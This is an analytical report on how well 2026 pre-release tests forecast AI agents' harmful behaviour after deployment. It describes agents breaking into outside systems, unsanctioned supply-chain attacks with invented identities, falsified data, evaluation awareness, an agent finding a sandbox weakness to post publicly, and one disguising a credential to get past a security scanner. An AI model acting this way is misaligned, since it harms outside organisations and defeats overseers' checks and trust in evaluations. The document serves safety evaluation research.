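Zero Energy shows almost nothing about what models tend to do without instructions to attack, because AISI had told them to take over that network. Tests that look for rule-breaking are more useful here. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations by taking out-of-scope or forbidden actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. But an agent that cheats inside its own sandbox would not affect most outsiders, so this figure does not predict break-ins.

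The damage a model causes depends partly on how outsiders respond. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on real systems, but a maintainer refused the malicious code that the model proposed during AISI's test. Testing the model alone could not have predicted this difference.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the incidents?

The safeguards on customers' agents were missing in most of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that these safeguards would have caught or blocked what happened. If they are right, the incidents make released models look more dangerous than they are.

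OpenAI supports its claim about Hugging Face with experiments it ran afterwards. It found that its filters for dangerous requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. This is easy to believe, because ExploitGym's tasks explicitly call for working attacks. But the agent that used a Hugging Face user's token in May was looking for a protein file, and a filter that recognises hacking tasks might not have flagged its work.

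OpenAI also built a new test of whether agents attack infrastructure outside their ExploitGym task. The attack rate with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the simpler research set-up. The remaining rate depends on the starting rate. In a similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked such infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. A hundredfold reduction would leave about 0.55%, equivalent to six or seven of the 1,200 agents that used the message board in July.

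OpenAI replayed some of the agents' actions through auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers, but outsiders can't assume that every customer uses it.

OpenAI calls the last two results preliminary. It also tested its safeguards on an attack that its staff had already studied, and METR had no mandate to check them. The replays are reasonable evidence that the safeguards would have interrupted this attack, but weaker evidence that they would interrupt one that develops differently.

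Anthropic's experiments support its claim less strongly. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated, which also misled the monitor Anthropic later ran on the malicious-package transcript. The same could happen with a customer's agent. The safeguards might still have worked, because a single flag can be enough if it stops the run.

The October tests by Trajectory Labs are a useful check because agents tried to attack Epoch AI's website even with Google's ordinary safeguards on. This doesn't show that another developer's safeguards would fail, but it is a reason for developers to test their safeguards on agents doing ordinary tasks as well as on requests for hacking.

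OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares agents with and without a policy telling them when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI put the agents in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. The table shows the share of runs with an unwanted outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
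|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised message to somebody outside | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's, which was already low. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard will help the next model as much as it helped an earlier one. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the rates are probably much higher than in everyday use.

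### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave well because it expects somebody to check, in which case the test understates the danger. It may instead attack because it thinks nothing around it is real, in which case the test may overstate the danger.

In the incidents, models also made the opposite mistake of taking real systems for simulated ones. Mythos 5 did this with the internet, and an OpenAI model did it with a stranger's website. A model that attacks only systems it believes are simulated is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell them from real ones.

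Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read finished transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored. The table compares real conversations, simulations built from them, and two kinds of specially written test. Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the test's designer didn't intend.

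| Source of the transcripts | Separate copy judged it a test | Reasoning mentioned a test | Reasoning mentioned grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulations built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The first column shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise specially written tests almost perfectly when asked, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking about whether it was being tested while it worked. The researchers found that the separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as questions worded like an exam, so evaluators could remove some of them fairly easily.

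Newer models appear to notice tests more often. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra tasks in six artificial environments over three days. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

This makes another of Apollo's results hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But Apollo warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the test and Apollo had so little time.

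One remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this in a simulation of its own staff's coding work, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models' stated awareness of being tested didn't explain the difference. However, this method misses runs in which a model suspects a test but doesn't say so in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so a future fall in these percentages might mean only that models mention their suspicions less often.

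### How many runs does it take to see a rare event?

Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, a rate of 0.0043%, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently has the same probability *p* of a break-in, a test of *n* runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding none. At Anthropic's rate, a test of 122 runs would find no break-ins about 99.5% of the time. An evaluator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

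Customers can easily run a model often enough for such rare events to matter. A million runs at the same rate would produce about 43 break-ins. A developer could therefore do several hundred runs in a careful test, find nothing, and release a model that later breaks into dozens of organisations.

Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents in AISI's live test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). That is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate, but the two rates measure different things.

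Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. AISI also counted deceptive messages and failed attempts. If it had counted only break-ins, it might have had few cases or none. AISI gave its agents open internet access and hard tasks, some of which looked impossible. Many of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond its assigned target.

AISI's overall rate also depends on how many runs it gave each model, because Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. Anthropic's rate may also be too low because its search overlooked the runs that contained the January incident.

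The estimate of 70,000 runs is only a rough guide because the risk varies from run to run. Four of Anthropic's six cases came from a single scenario, in which a fictional target's name resembled a real company's. An evaluator who happened to include that scenario might see a break-in quickly, but could run 70,000 tests without it and never see one of that kind.

A test that finds nothing is useful if readers know which rates it rules out. After *n* independent runs with no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs in which Apollo explained the harm that false data would cause. Its true rate of falsification under those conditions could be as high as about 0.015%, more than three times Anthropic's rate of break-ins.

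### Models and situations that release tests miss

OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, so a rule requiring safety tests only before public release would not have covered it. The harm also began during a test. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that Astra-based models must pass before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. These tests cover some internal use, but agents can also reach outsiders during training, before there is a finished model to test.

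Tests can also leave out the situation that leads to trouble. A test with one agent in an empty sandbox would not have revealed how the ExploitGym agents behaved once they found each other's messages. OpenAI has since built a browsing test with a simulated message board that contains improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests don't yet cover unrequested communication between agents working for the same user, which it has seen internally.

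Test results also depend on how long an agent has to work. OpenAI allowed some ExploitGym agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and agents were more likely to join the message board when they reasoned for longer. A developer that tests only short tasks may miss what an agent does after several hours. But the July agents may be a poor guide to a customer's agent that has a small budget and stops after ten minutes.

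### A simulated attack on open-source software

After its live test went wrong, AISI studied the same behaviour in a simulated environment, without involving outsiders. It gave Astra a difficult cyber evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Nothing was actually connected, and other language models wrote the response to every command, including replies from the websites and people Astra tried to contact.

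AISI published its main results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, somebody tampers with software that the intended victim and often many other people will install. Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had done to a real maintainer in July.

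Astra's system card, published three weeks earlier, gives different figures from AISI's test. Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds, and in two of 500 when AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly. It is unclear why the later figure, 29.2%, is higher. AISI may have changed the scenarios or what it counted. Either change would be a reason not to treat 29.2% as a fixed property of the model.

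Based on this test, clear limits in the instructions should make this behaviour much rarer in similar tasks, though not eliminate it. Astra is also likely to do it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests under the same conditions.

AISI's test can't predict how often Astra will attack outsiders in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and most customers don't give their agents hacking challenges. Astra also asked for permission in 81% of the runs reported in the system card, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply from AISI. A customer who was present could have refused, but an agent running overnight might get no better answer than an automated reply.

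The test is also harder to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. AISI concluded only that the model could "possibly" attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

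Astra looks more dangerous to outsiders than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, but much safer on one that OpenAI ran. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the agent was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did.

Both results can be correct. Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without applying the same restraint to a public software project. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so it reflects ability as well as tendency, and a less capable model might start an attack but fail to finish it. A developer that publishes only one of these tests could mislead outsiders about which model to worry about. Six days after releasing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed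 failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Forecasts based on real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method in June that comes closer to a proper forecast. Williams and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
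2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Automated graders check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate search looks for new kinds.
4. The researchers record the rates as predictions. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real figures. The predictions used an improvement they made to the method after the model's release, so they weren't quite what OpenAI could have predicted beforehand. This is still the strongest evidence here about how well such tests predict behaviour after release, because the researchers recorded a forecast and then checked it against the outcome.

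Across several releases, when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though they were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix. If a developer underestimated break-ins by the same factor, a forecast of five victims would correspond to about 100 actual victims.

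None of the 20 predictions was about break-ins. The researchers studied ChatGPT conversations and excluded business customers, coding agents and software built on OpenAI's models. They also simulated only one reply at a time, while an agent may take hundreds of steps before it leaves its assigned task. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

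Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. A new model connected to real systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to imitate the tools, and gave it copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. When the imitating model had all these aids, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run of coding work mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

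Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used this approach to simulate 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one Astra run, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra had fewer serious flags overall but searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents used other people's credentials in several of the year's incidents, so that increase may matter more to outsiders than the overall improvement.

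OpenAI published this forecast in the system card on release day, so the card couldn't include the outcome. OpenAI also warns that the forecast mainly covers use by its own staff and doesn't directly measure safety among customers. OpenAI could still publish the matching figures from real use, which would show whether the simulation's forecast about credentials was accurate.

Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly check a developer's forecasts about a chatbot, but nobody has shown that public conversations work as well for agents.

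### Replaying what went wrong

Developers can also turn past failures into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI found nothing in its tests that ruled out limited internal use, but the model then misbehaved in ways the tests had not covered.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve its method for a public contest in training small language models, and to post the results only on Slack. The contest's instructions told entrants to submit their work on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the work publicly. Earlier models had given up at this step. They had seemed well behaved partly because they weren't persistent enough to get out of the sandbox, so their test results were a poor guide to how a more persistent model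 would behave.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised it to get it past the scanner. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity.

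OpenAI gave no figures for the replay and didn't publish a prediction of how often the model would misbehave after its return. It later reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks, which is encouraging but can't show whether a forecast was accurate. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour may therefore mean that the safeguards helped, or only that the model happened to act differently.

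OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Its reassurance covered limited internal use with the new safeguards, but the Hugging Face agents ran in an evaluation with many safeguards off. A replay can help check a repair, but it tests only the conditions that somebody thought to replay. AISI's simulated test has the same limit because it was also developed from known incidents. AISI calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent unsolved problem.

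### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI argues that because no set of tests will cover everything, developers should release models to a few users first, monitor them closely and be ready to withdraw access. Limited use of the long-horizon model supports this, because it exposed failures that the tests had missed. But OpenAI published no expected failure rate before limited use began, so the results don't show that its tests could predict such failures.

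Unlike a simulation, a stage of real use can harm outsiders. At Anthropic's rate of break-ins, a developer would need about 70,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing one, which would have a real victim unless the safeguards stopped it in time. The first users may also be unusual. A model that behaves well for OpenAI's staff, or for a large bank with its own security team, may behave differently for a customer who gives it every password and leaves it running overnight.

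Developers could make staged release more informative by publishing a forecast before each stage. The forecast should cover events that matter to outsiders, such as the model using a stranger's credentials or trying to get past another organisation's access controls. It should include attempts that the safeguards block, because attempts are more common than break-ins and the developer would learn sooner whether its forecast was wrong.

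The developer should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. For example, it might predict one such attempt in 100,000 runs and then see four or more in the first 100,000. If the forecast were correct, that would happen only about 2% of the time, so the developer would have good reason to pause before giving the model to anyone else.
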